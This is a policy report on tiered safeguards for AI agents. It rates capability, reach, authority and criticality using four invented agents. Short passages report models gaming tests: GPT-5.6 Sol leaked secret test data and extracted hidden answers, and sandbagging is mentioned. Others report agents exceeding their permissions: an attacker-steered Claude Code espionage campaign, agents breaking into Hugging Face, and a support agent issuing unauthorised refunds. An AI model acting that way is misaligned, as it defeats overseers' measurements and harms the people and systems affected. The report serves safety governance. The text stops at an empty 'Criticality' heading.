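# Scaling safeguards for AI agents to both capability and breadth of deployment

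## Why a trigger might need both capability and breadth

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing records, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the next step to the user, an agent breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, so its mistakes turn into actions. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a Chinese legal commentary on agents, gives the example of a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but also has permission to issue refunds, and issues them.

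A safeguard is any measure, such as an access check, monitoring or shutdown, that lowers the chance or size of harm from an agent. Developers usually call these measures "mitigations". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts them into five groups: limits on what a model knows, training that shapes its behaviour, automated detection of misuse, control over who may use it and how, and help for outside defenders. Safeguards cost money and restrict what people can do with an agent, so applying the strictest set to every agent would be wasteful, and someone has to decide which agents get which safeguards.

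Triggers and tiers are the usual way to decide which safeguards an agent needs. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to apply stronger safeguards when an agent meets it. A tier is a level with a set of safeguards that every agent assigned to it must have. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, explains that fixing these in advance helps because a company has to work out what could go wrong, and commit to a response, before it has a finished product that it wants to sell.

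Most triggers for advanced AI measure capability, which is what an agent can do when testers draw out its full abilities, regardless of how people use it. Some newer proposals also measure how people have deployed the agent: how many use it, what it may do without asking permission, and what would break if it failed.

### How safeguards came to follow capability tests

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, name three developer frameworks that tie safeguards to capability: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (which requires safeguards at two levels, High and Critical) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the developer sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one must have tighter security and stricter controls on its release. Regulators have often used a cruder version of this approach,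 with training compute as a stand-in for capability.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical procedure in which the developer first tests whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with making chemical or biological weapons. If it does, the developer then applies safeguards, checks how well they work and considers the deployment context when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

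There are good reasons to start with capability. Caputo and colleagues point out that capability tests are fairly simple to run and don't require estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which is much harder. Developers can also test a model during training, and can even forecast its abilities from the planned computation and data before training starts, but they can count its users only after release.

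The same memo lists weaknesses. A model's abilities can be uneven, so a weak overall result can hide one dangerous skill. A test result is also only a lower bound, because a better method of drawing out the model's abilities might get more from it. Better testing would help with both problems, but it wouldn't close a gap created by the order of the two stages. Deployment context counts only for models that have already crossed a capability threshold. If a model stays below every threshold, the framework requires nothing more of anyone when the number of users goes from a thousand to fifty million, or when a customer connects the model to a power grid. An agent built on such a model may well have safeguards anyway, since companies do ordinary product-safety work and other laws apply.

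The expected harm from an agent is roughly the number of actions it takes, times the chance that an action goes wrong, times the damage when one does. Capability affects both the chance of error and the damage, and can push them in opposite directions, because a more skilled agent may make fewer mistakes yet do far more damage in the hands of an attacker. It has almost no effect on the number of actions. Caputo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a risk management perspective. They want capability tests to remain the baseline, but argue that tiers should also reflect how a system could become a threat once people deploy it, including who might misuse it and in what surroundings.

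### Reach, authority and criticality

Breadth of deployment combines reach, authority and criticality, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "scale of deployment". Reach is how many people use an agent, or how many copies of it run. Authority is what the agent may do, given its credentials, tools, spending limits and right to act without approval. Criticality is how much damage follows if the systems it touches fail.

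An agent's capability and breadth of deployment can change separately. An administrator can raise an agent's authority in a few minutes by giving it a new password, without adding users or changing the model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares an agent that books irreversible outside payments with little review and one that drafts internal memos. The two could run on the same model and still belong in different tiers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly observes that a wrong recommendation can matter more when the agent may act on it than when it only displays it.

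Criticality is different because it depends on where a system is used. Toh and Jain place systems in fields such as aviation, defence and infrastructure control in a higher tier than equally capable general-purpose systems, because the same ability has a different worst case in each field. An agent that may change any setting has great authority, but its mistakes do little harm if the settings belong to an office coffee machine.

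Terms vary across the literature, which makes proposals harder to compare. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores "action authority" on a scale from read-only access to the power to execute transactions, which is close to authority as defined here. However, its "system reach" counts the computer systems an agent can access rather than its users. Its "blast radius" ranges from a single user to a whole enterprise or the public, so it combines reach with the size of the harm.

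### Four invented agents

Four invented agents illustrate the differences. Their ratings, also invented, run from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

| Agent | What it does and for whom | Capability | Reach | Authority | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds software flaws unaided for 400 users at 40 vetted organisations | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | Handles email and small purchases for 50 million people | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
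| C | Adjusts equipment settings for 60 users at 12 electricity companies | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D | Runs research code inside its developer, in 1,000 copies, with no outside users | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Agent A is included because it is dangerous if misused and very few people have it. Agent B is an unremarkable agent that a great many people rely on. Agent C has modest abilities and few users but can interfere with the electricity supply, so it tests whether a design accounts for authority and criticality. Agent D has never been sold, and it tests whether a design covers agents that a developer uses only internally.

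Suppose a trigger calls for stronger safeguards whenever an agent rates 3 or more on the one thing the trigger measures. A capability trigger would then catch Agents A and D but miss B and C. If a faulty update led B to make a wrong purchase for one in every 10,000 users, 5,000 people would be affected, though no single mistake would be serious. C might cause serious harm with a single mistake.

A trigger that measures reach alone catches Agent B but misses Agent A, which has 400 users, even though one malicious user could be enough to cause serious harm. According to Liu and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into espionage against roughly 30 targets, with the agent carrying out around 80–90% of the attack autonomously. Claude Code was a commercial product, so a reach trigger might well have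 covered it. But one group carried out the espionage, and the number of other customers would have been a very poor guide to how much that group could do.

A trigger based on users also misses Agent D, which has no customers. An outsider could still steal the underlying model, or the agent could do damage from inside the developer's own network. Caputo and colleagues would have developers protect a model against theft from the start of development, which a trigger that applies only once there are users could not require.

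A trigger that fires when either capability or reach is high enough catches agents A, B and D. It still misses agent C, the one at the power company, which rates 2 for capability and 1 for reach, even though its failure would arguably hurt the most people soonest. Adding a user count to a capability test therefore doesn't fully account for deployment, which is the main reason for splitting breadth into three.

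A trigger for advanced AI may not need to cover Agent C if electricity regulators already do, or Agent B if consumer law does. Where sector rules apply to agents, a second layer of safeguards might only duplicate them. But sector rules do not always apply. Liu and colleagues note that American guidance on model risk in banking explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, even though the field has long supervised automated systems. That is one sector in one country, and other sectors may not have the same gap.

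A more practical objection is that a developer can test capability in its own laboratory, but often only the customer knows what an agent is allowed to do and which systems it touches. Caputo and colleagues accept a version of this problem and suggest that governments and others may have to supply part of what a fuller assessment needs. A trigger with four measures will also be slower and more expensive to run than one with a single measure, and each extra measure is one more to get wrong or understate. These drawbacks seem acceptable for agents like B and C, which a capability test cannot pick out. They are harder to justify for an agent with low ratings on every measure, and a sensible design would let such agents through after a short check.

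### How far proposals have got

Partial designs exist in law, company frameworks and research papers. They differ in which measures they leave out and in their combining rule, which turns the capability and breadth ratings into a tier.

The EU AI Act's criteria for identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risk include user numbers as well as capability. The company frameworks described earlier factor in deployment only after a model crosses a capability threshold. Toh and Jain combine capability with autonomy, field of use and declared purpose, but do not count users. Liu and colleagues cover authority and the spread of harm in detail for agents that organisations build for themselves, but their core scoring does not test the underlying model's capability. *Recursive Governance* (2026) bases its score on impact, autonomy and access to tools. Each of these approaches would misclassify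 at least one agent like A, B, C or D, or classify it correctly only by luck.

The closest approach by an official body comes from China. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the framework grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, using three factors: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. These correspond roughly to criticality, capability and reach, but authority has no separate factor. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding, but they expect China to turn such guidance into technical standards quickly. Ten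 days after the release, TC260 was already inviting organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

The draft of that standard, released on 15 July 2026, changes the list of factors. According to China Briefing, a business publication, it classifies applications by scenario, task and intelligence capability. Tasks range from generating content to supporting decisions to autonomous control, so task type is close to a measure of authority. Scale is no longer listed, but it may still affect the final grade, which depends on the probability and severity of harm, because severity could include the number of people affected. The draft is open for comment until September 2027, so adoption is some way off.

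TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026, with one appendix on principles for grading risk and another on managing the risks of agents. Its preface describes growth in both capability and breadth, with models getting better at planning long tasks and their use spreading from a few professional settings to the general public.

None of the earlier designs is an adopted trigger that combines capability with reach, authority and criticality, but one may still exist. The two appendices of Framework 3.0 could together supply all four measures, and a company may well apply such a rule internally without publishing it.

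## Rating what an agent can do

A capability rating could apply to the model, which is what developers name, test and release, or to the whole agent. A model on its own only produces outputs such as text. In an agent, the surrounding software (often called a "scaffold" or "harness") feeds the model information, records earlier steps and passes the model's commands to tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines an agent as this whole system, with one or more models inside it.

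The software around a model, called a harness, can greatly change its test results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a specialised one. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar puzzle environments. A tester who had only the standard harness would have rated a much weaker system than the one OpenAI could run.

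The rating should therefore cover the model together with its tools and surrounding software. A developer might ship an agent with two tools, but a determined user could connect ten more, so a capability test should use the most capable set-up that someone with access could plausibly build. Authority, meaning what the agent has permission to do in its actual job, gets a separate rating.

### Drawing out full ability

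Testers call drawing out an agent's full ability "elicitation". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they use the most powerful settings, the best scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. They use this version because refusals can hide abilities that an attacker may find a way to unlock. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), testers should also train the model further, or "fine-tune" it, because outsiders could do the same.

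OpenAI runs automated tests before each deployment that the framework covers. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives" can follow, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or studies in a biology laboratory. An internal group of company leaders then weighs the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and recommends a decision. The group can discount a flawed test, but this also gives a company that wants to release a product some room to explain away an inconvenient score.

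The result is still only a lower bound, and outside testers often have little time to look for a better set-up, while an attacker could spend months looking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and used five tasks (METR, 2026). A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". In that case, OpenAI would look for a test method that overcomes the problem, or else rate the model on a cautious upper estimate of its results.

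### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. A Critical model must have safeguards in place even during development.

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes a bottleneck that currently limits attackers. It could do that by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, using tools but no human help, it could find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it could invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

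*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the definition of High is vague and that the definition of Critical seems extremely demanding. It also points out that an AI system could greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automated their work. OpenAI partly met this objection in a December 2025 post, which counts a model as High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, or if it can write a working attack on an unknown flaw in a well-defended system. High and Critical then differ mostly in how many systems the model can break into, how severe the flaws are and how much human help it needs, all of which are matters of degree.

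A rating applies only to the system that the testers examined, so some changes require a new test. OpenAI requires one for new frontier models, agents that substantially advance the state of the art (including significant ones that only its own staff use) and updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. An existing model also needs retesting if its deployment changes significantly, for example if customers can now fine-tune it, the company publishes its weights or it gains major new features. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a new evaluation and safety review when a system moves from sealed-off research to employee use, and again when it moves to outside release.

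The framework's examples don't include growth in the number of users. But more users may discover better ways to draw out an agent's abilities, and OpenAI says it watches for new techniques and reassesses its tests when needed.

### Capability is separate from autonomy

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and they describe five levels of it, each named after the user's role.

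| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and asks for the user's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
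| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The same agent, with the same model, tools and environment, could run at any of these levels. A highly capable agent might have to ask for approval before every step, while a simple one that can only use a calculator might run all day unsupervised.

In capability tests, a human approval step can hide what an agent is able to do. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that earns money on its own with a level 4 agent that fails the same test only because it needs someone to click "approve". If a user would readily click, the two agents pose similar risks. Testers should rate capability as if every approval had been given, and count the right to act without approval as part of the agent's authority.

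Autonomy still needs to be checked, since a developer might claim a lower level than the agent really has. The same essay proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the maximum level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. To find the level, testers would first run the agent with no human help and then add more help each round until it passed. Because the result also depends on skill, a weak agent designed never to consult anyone could fail the first round and get a lower level than its design deserves, so testers would also need to look at how the developer built it.

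### When the measuring instrument fails

METR's "time horizon" is one of the best-known measures of what agents can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent and works out the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent takes. In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on those 31.

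In June 2026 METR tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one task it hid code in its practice submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The capability estimate depended on how the testers scored these cheating attempts (METR, 2026).

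| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

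None of the three rules is obviously right for a safeguard trigger. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for rating whether an agent can do the assigned work honestly, but it ignores the skill needed to break into a test environment, which is close to the skill a cybersecurity test should detect. Counting cheating as success can overstate the agent's ability, since a model that steals the answer to a 100-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 100 hours of work.

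METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of others at software and research tasks and did not reach Critical for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The judgement seems reasonable, but it is much weaker than a measurement, and part of the evidence came from the company being evaluated. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

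METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models had to design tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A single number would hide the gap between this result and the models' strong coding.

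Benchmarks can also make agents look better than they are. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents perform substantially worse when testers judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. This is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of what an agent will do in an office, but a weaker reason to lower a capability rating, because employees using an agent for everyday work aren't trying to draw out everything it can do.

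### When testers cannot rule a level out

A trigger for safeguards needs a default for cases where tests can neither confirm nor exclude a dangerous level of capability. The cautious default is to assume the agent has reached that level until someone can rule it out. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Astra before its release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* says that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

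The classification came 25 days later, on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

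This is strong evidence of unusual skill. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may well have had more evidence than it published. Its results come from a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get, which is the right choice for a capability test.

The main argument for the cautious default is that wrongly leaving safeguards off could do far more damage than wrongly applying them. Suppose temporary safeguards cost $1 billion and might prevent $200 billion in harm. They are then worth applying if they have more than a 0.5% chance of preventing it. These figures are invented, but OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Waiting for proof would also have left Astra under weaker controls for 25 days while staff were using it.

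OpenAI's earlier warnings offer some further support. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching a High rating in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. In December 2025 it began planning as though every new model could be High in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating a newly released model as High. These cases suggest that the warnings were well founded, but they are few, and OpenAI issued both the warnings and the ratings.

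OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the precautions brought "great cost and delays" to research, with many projects still paused on 18 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The default was not the only cause, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might also stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

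More fundamentally, the "cannot rule out" rule sets no limit on how small a chance counts. If a 0.5% chance is enough to justify safeguards, and tests are as unreliable as METR found, a developer might never be able to rule out Critical for any strong model. Every such model would then get the same rating, which would make the rating much less informative. The rule also gives developers who are already willing to apply the safeguards little reason to run better tests, and it gives those who are unwilling a strong reason to declare doubts settled early.

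A written trigger could reduce these problems by specifying in advance what would rule a level out. It might list the tasks the agent must fail, the tools testers must give it and how many hours they must spend trying. It could also set a date by which someone must confirm or withdraw a provisional rating. OpenAI had not prepared everything in advance. Its 2025 framework said the company expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

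### Capability ratings for the four agents

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, can define the top two ratings on the invented scale. An agent rates 4 if it reaches Critical in any field or testers cannot rule that out, and 3 if the same is true of High. It rates 2 if it handles ordinary multi-step tasks but stays below High in every field, and 1 if it can do only narrow, scripted work.

Agent A, the flaw finder, rates 4. Critical requires working attacks on well-protected systems as well as finding flaws unaided, so this example assumes that testers have seen A write several such attacks. GPT-6 Cyber is a real system with a similar profile. OpenAI rated it Critical and released it to a few vetted customers in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux,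 588 of them previously unknown. Vetting customers doesn't lower the capability rating, because it doesn't change what the model can do.

Agent B, the email and shopping assistant, rates 2 for capability, provided that its underlying model stays below High when testers give it better tools and remove its refusals. B's simple job is not evidence that the model would stay below High. If the developer had built B on a model like Astra, B would rate 4 even if people only ever used it to buy groceries.

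Agent C also rates 2 for capability. It adjusts equipment at electricity companies, but the danger comes from the equipment and from C's permission to change it, which count as criticality and authority. Running C at level 5, with its users only observing, would not raise its capability either.

The rating of 4 for Agent D, which runs research code at its developer, is the least certain. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI sets High at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to place a real developer on such a scale. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential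 RSI in 2027* quotes METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with significant uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubling is well short of a fivefold increase, although the two figures use different baselines. If D's developer had similar evidence, a rater who wanted proof that D had reached Critical would give it a 3. D gets a 4 here because its developer has not been able to rule out Critical.

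## Rating how widely and how deeply an agent is deployed

Agents B and C both rate 2 for capability, although one handles email for 50 million people and the other adjusts equipment at 12 electricity companies. The ratings for reach, authority and criticality have to reflect that difference. The developer can usually supply the number of accounts, but customers have to provide much of the other information, and a regulator may be best able to judge how much depends on a particular system.

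### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Direct interaction includes typing a prompt into a chatbot or calling the model from other software through an application programming interface (API). The study leaves out indirect exposure, such as reading an article that a model wrote, because otherwise nearly every internet user would fall within the reach of every major model.

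Under the proposal, each company that offers a model would report every month how many users had sent it more than N requests. N would be higher than 1, to leave out people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users. If a service doesn't require registration, the company would count IP addresses instead, which is less accurate because one person may use several. An authority would then add up the figures for each model across all the companies that offer it.

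A company would have to start reporting once it served enough users across all its models, probably in the thousands. Röttger and colleagues expect this rule to cover hundreds of companies. A model would need many more users, probably millions, before its reach counted towards classifying it as a systemic risk. Little public information exists on how many users each model has, so the researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

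API figures can greatly undercount users, because a company that builds an app on a model may appear as one API user even if the app has a million customers. The study proposes that the app's provider report its users too, and accepts a little double counting as a result. This should work for a chatbot, but it helps much less when a company uses agents to process its own invoices, because there may be no app and no further users to report.

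The study rejects surveys because people often don't know which version of a model they are using. It also rejects public figures such as downloads and search traffic, which measure popularity better than use.

Röttger and colleagues are concerned mostly with harms from bias. A model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it may sway few people in any one conversation, but the effect could add up over millions of conversations. Such harm requires neither an advanced model nor a malicious user. They conclude that harms of reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", but are probably less severe than the worst harms of capability because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

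That conclusion about present harm is plausible, but the study infers it from the wide use of biased models and does not measure the harm. The claim about severity fits chatbots better than agents, because a reader can still reject a biased answer after seeing it, while a bad purchase by an agent has already gone through.

Röttger and colleagues also exclude the use of models in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance, so Agent C would rate very low by their count. They warn that a reach criterion could burden more companies and would require regulators to understand social effects as well as security.

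### Why user counts fit agents badly

The number of users can be a very poor measure of how much agents do. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each running agent averaged over 1,000 decisions a day, all for a single company.

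OpenAI's figures for its coding agent, Codex, show a similar gap. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), only about 17% of active users at outside organisations used Codex, but it produced 63% of those organisations' output. (OpenAI measures output in tokens, which are small chunks of text.)

User counts still work for many customers. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from Jellyfish Research, found in 30 days of Claude Code data that 84% of users ran no more than two agents at a time. For them, counting users and counting copies would give similar results. The data cover only one tool, but they suggest that user counts mislead mainly for a small group of very heavy users. If N is below 20, a monthly count of users above N requests includes someone who sends 20 requests and someone who sends 2 million as one user each.

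Agents also affect people who never chose to use them. Suppose a company has an agent make 10 million three-minute phone calls in a month. The agent has one user, but if it calls for ten hours a day, about 1,700 copies must run at once. The number of copies is a better measure of scale than the number of users, but it still leaves out the millions of people who answered the phone. The argument against counting indirect exposure is weak here, because the company can easily count the phone numbers it dialled.

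### Copies, actions and credentials

The number of copies running at once is probably the best addition to a user count. Whoever hosts the agent can measure it, as Anthropic's figure shows. The main weakness of this measure is that it ignores how busy each copy is. A copy that waits six hours for a calculation to finish counts the same as one that sends an email every second.

Actions per day would account for this, and expected harm also depends on the number of actions. But companies count different things. Anthropic counts decisions, while Salesforce counts "Agentic Work Units", which are whole tasks that might each involve many decisions. Volume is also a poor guide to seriousness. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* cites roughly 17,600 attacker actions in the July intrusion at Hugging Face. That is a tiny fraction of a billion decisions, yet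 the agent stole credentials from another company. Until companies agree on what an action is, the count is more useful as supporting evidence than as part of a rating.

Credentials are easier to define, but counts of them are harder to interpret because many belong to ordinary software rather than agents. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity leaders, found 109 machine identities for every human one. A machine identity is an account, key or certificate that software uses to prove what it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports a separate survey in which 74% of organisations used agents or other automation that needed credentials.

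Estimates of the ratio vary widely. Security Point Break's blog post *the identity industry found a better customer* (2026) contrasts KPMG's figure of 80 to 1 with the 25 to 50 commonly given at an industry conference, and suggests that vendors may be exaggerating the market. ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* cites research by another security company that puts some sectors near 500 to 1. Palo Alto Networks also sells identity security. Even an exact count would not measure reach well, because one administrator's key can give more access than a hundred read-only keys. What the credentials allow matters more, and should be rated under authority.

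The scale below therefore uses only users and copies. An agent gets the higher of its two ratings.

| Reach rating | People who use the agent in a month | Most copies running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 2 | Up to 1 million | Up to 10,000 |
| 3 | Up to 10 million | Up to 100,000 |
| 4 | More than 10 million | More than 100,000 |

These thresholds are invented. The threshold of 1 million users follows the Joint Research Centre study's suggestion of a trigger in the millions, but the thresholds for copies are rougher guesses. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents were a single deployment, they would rate 3 even without outside customers. The phone agent would rate 2. A stricter version of the scale could count everyone an agent contacts as a user. The phone agent would then rate 3 if it called several million different people.

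### Authority

The FedScoop article is an opinion piece from September 2026 by Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who helps organisations adopt AI. He proposes that US federal agencies match their controls to what an AI system may do, using a ladder with three levels:

- Advisory AI reads approved information and proposes outputs, while a person remains responsible for acting. Ordinary privacy, accuracy and review rules are enough.
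- Bounded agents take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment. They get short-lived credentials and only the access they need, the agency logs everything they do, and they need approval before moving into more important systems.
- Consequential agents can run code in live systems, contact outsiders without review, alter important records or make decisions with legal or financial effects. Before allowing this, an agency would need independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, a quick way to revoke credentials and a tested plan for incidents.

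Every agent would also come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, network access, data access, permission to run code, ability to contact outsiders and the actions it can take without approval. The statement would sensibly include spending limits too.

Many organisations might struggle to fill in such a statement. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that most organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access. A rater could fill gaps by assuming the agent has every permission the customer can't rule out, which would also give customers a reason to find out what their agents can access.

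Tsipursky offers no evidence that agencies using such a ladder have fewer incidents, but the ladder is simple and usefully separates proposing an action from taking it. Its top level is too broad, because it would include both an assistant that sends a routine email without review and an agent that can change live production code.

A finer division needs a list of the things agents do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) provides one in its Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which is different from the ARC framework by Liu and colleagues. The paper uses "capabilities" for actions an agent can carry out by itself with its tools and resources, so much of the list concerns what this report calls authority.

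| Group | Capabilities in the framework |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning, delegating to other agents, choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversing, handling images and sound, issuing official communications, making business transactions, searching the internet, operating a computer through its screen, connecting to other software |
| Operational | Running code, managing files and data, managing systems |

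Khoo and colleagues list actions rather than tools because many tools do the same thing and a single tool may allow many actions. They identify the risks that come with each capability, then choose controls for the risks that matter. Counting an agent's capabilities would be a poor way to rate its authority, because an agent whose only capability from the operational group is "managing systems" might still be able to shut down a factory, while a research assistant that plans, converses and searches the web can change very little.

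Agents' permissions seem to be growing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it or act on the outside world. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, driven by general-purpose tools such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether agents called the tools. Röttger and colleagues reject this sort of evidence for setting a trigger, but it is more convincing as a sign of the general trend.

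General-purpose tools are especially hard to rate. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose, but one that controls a browser could do almost anything the logged-in user can. The rating should be based on the most consequential action the agent's permissions allow, even if its instructions tell it to do something else. The order-lookup agent that can also issue refunds should therefore be rated as an agent that issues refunds.

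| Authority rating | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read and propose, while a person carries out every action |
| 2 | Act without approval where people can undo the action or a fixed limit keeps it small |
| 3 | Run code, change shared records or make larger commitments without approval, but not change live operations or its own permissions |
| 4 | Change live operations without approval in ways that may be hard to undo, or expand its own permissions |

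An approval step should lower the rating only if someone has time to look at what they are approving. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every agent action before it goes ahead. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Such monitoring may be a good safeguard, but the agents still act without a person's approval.

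### Criticality

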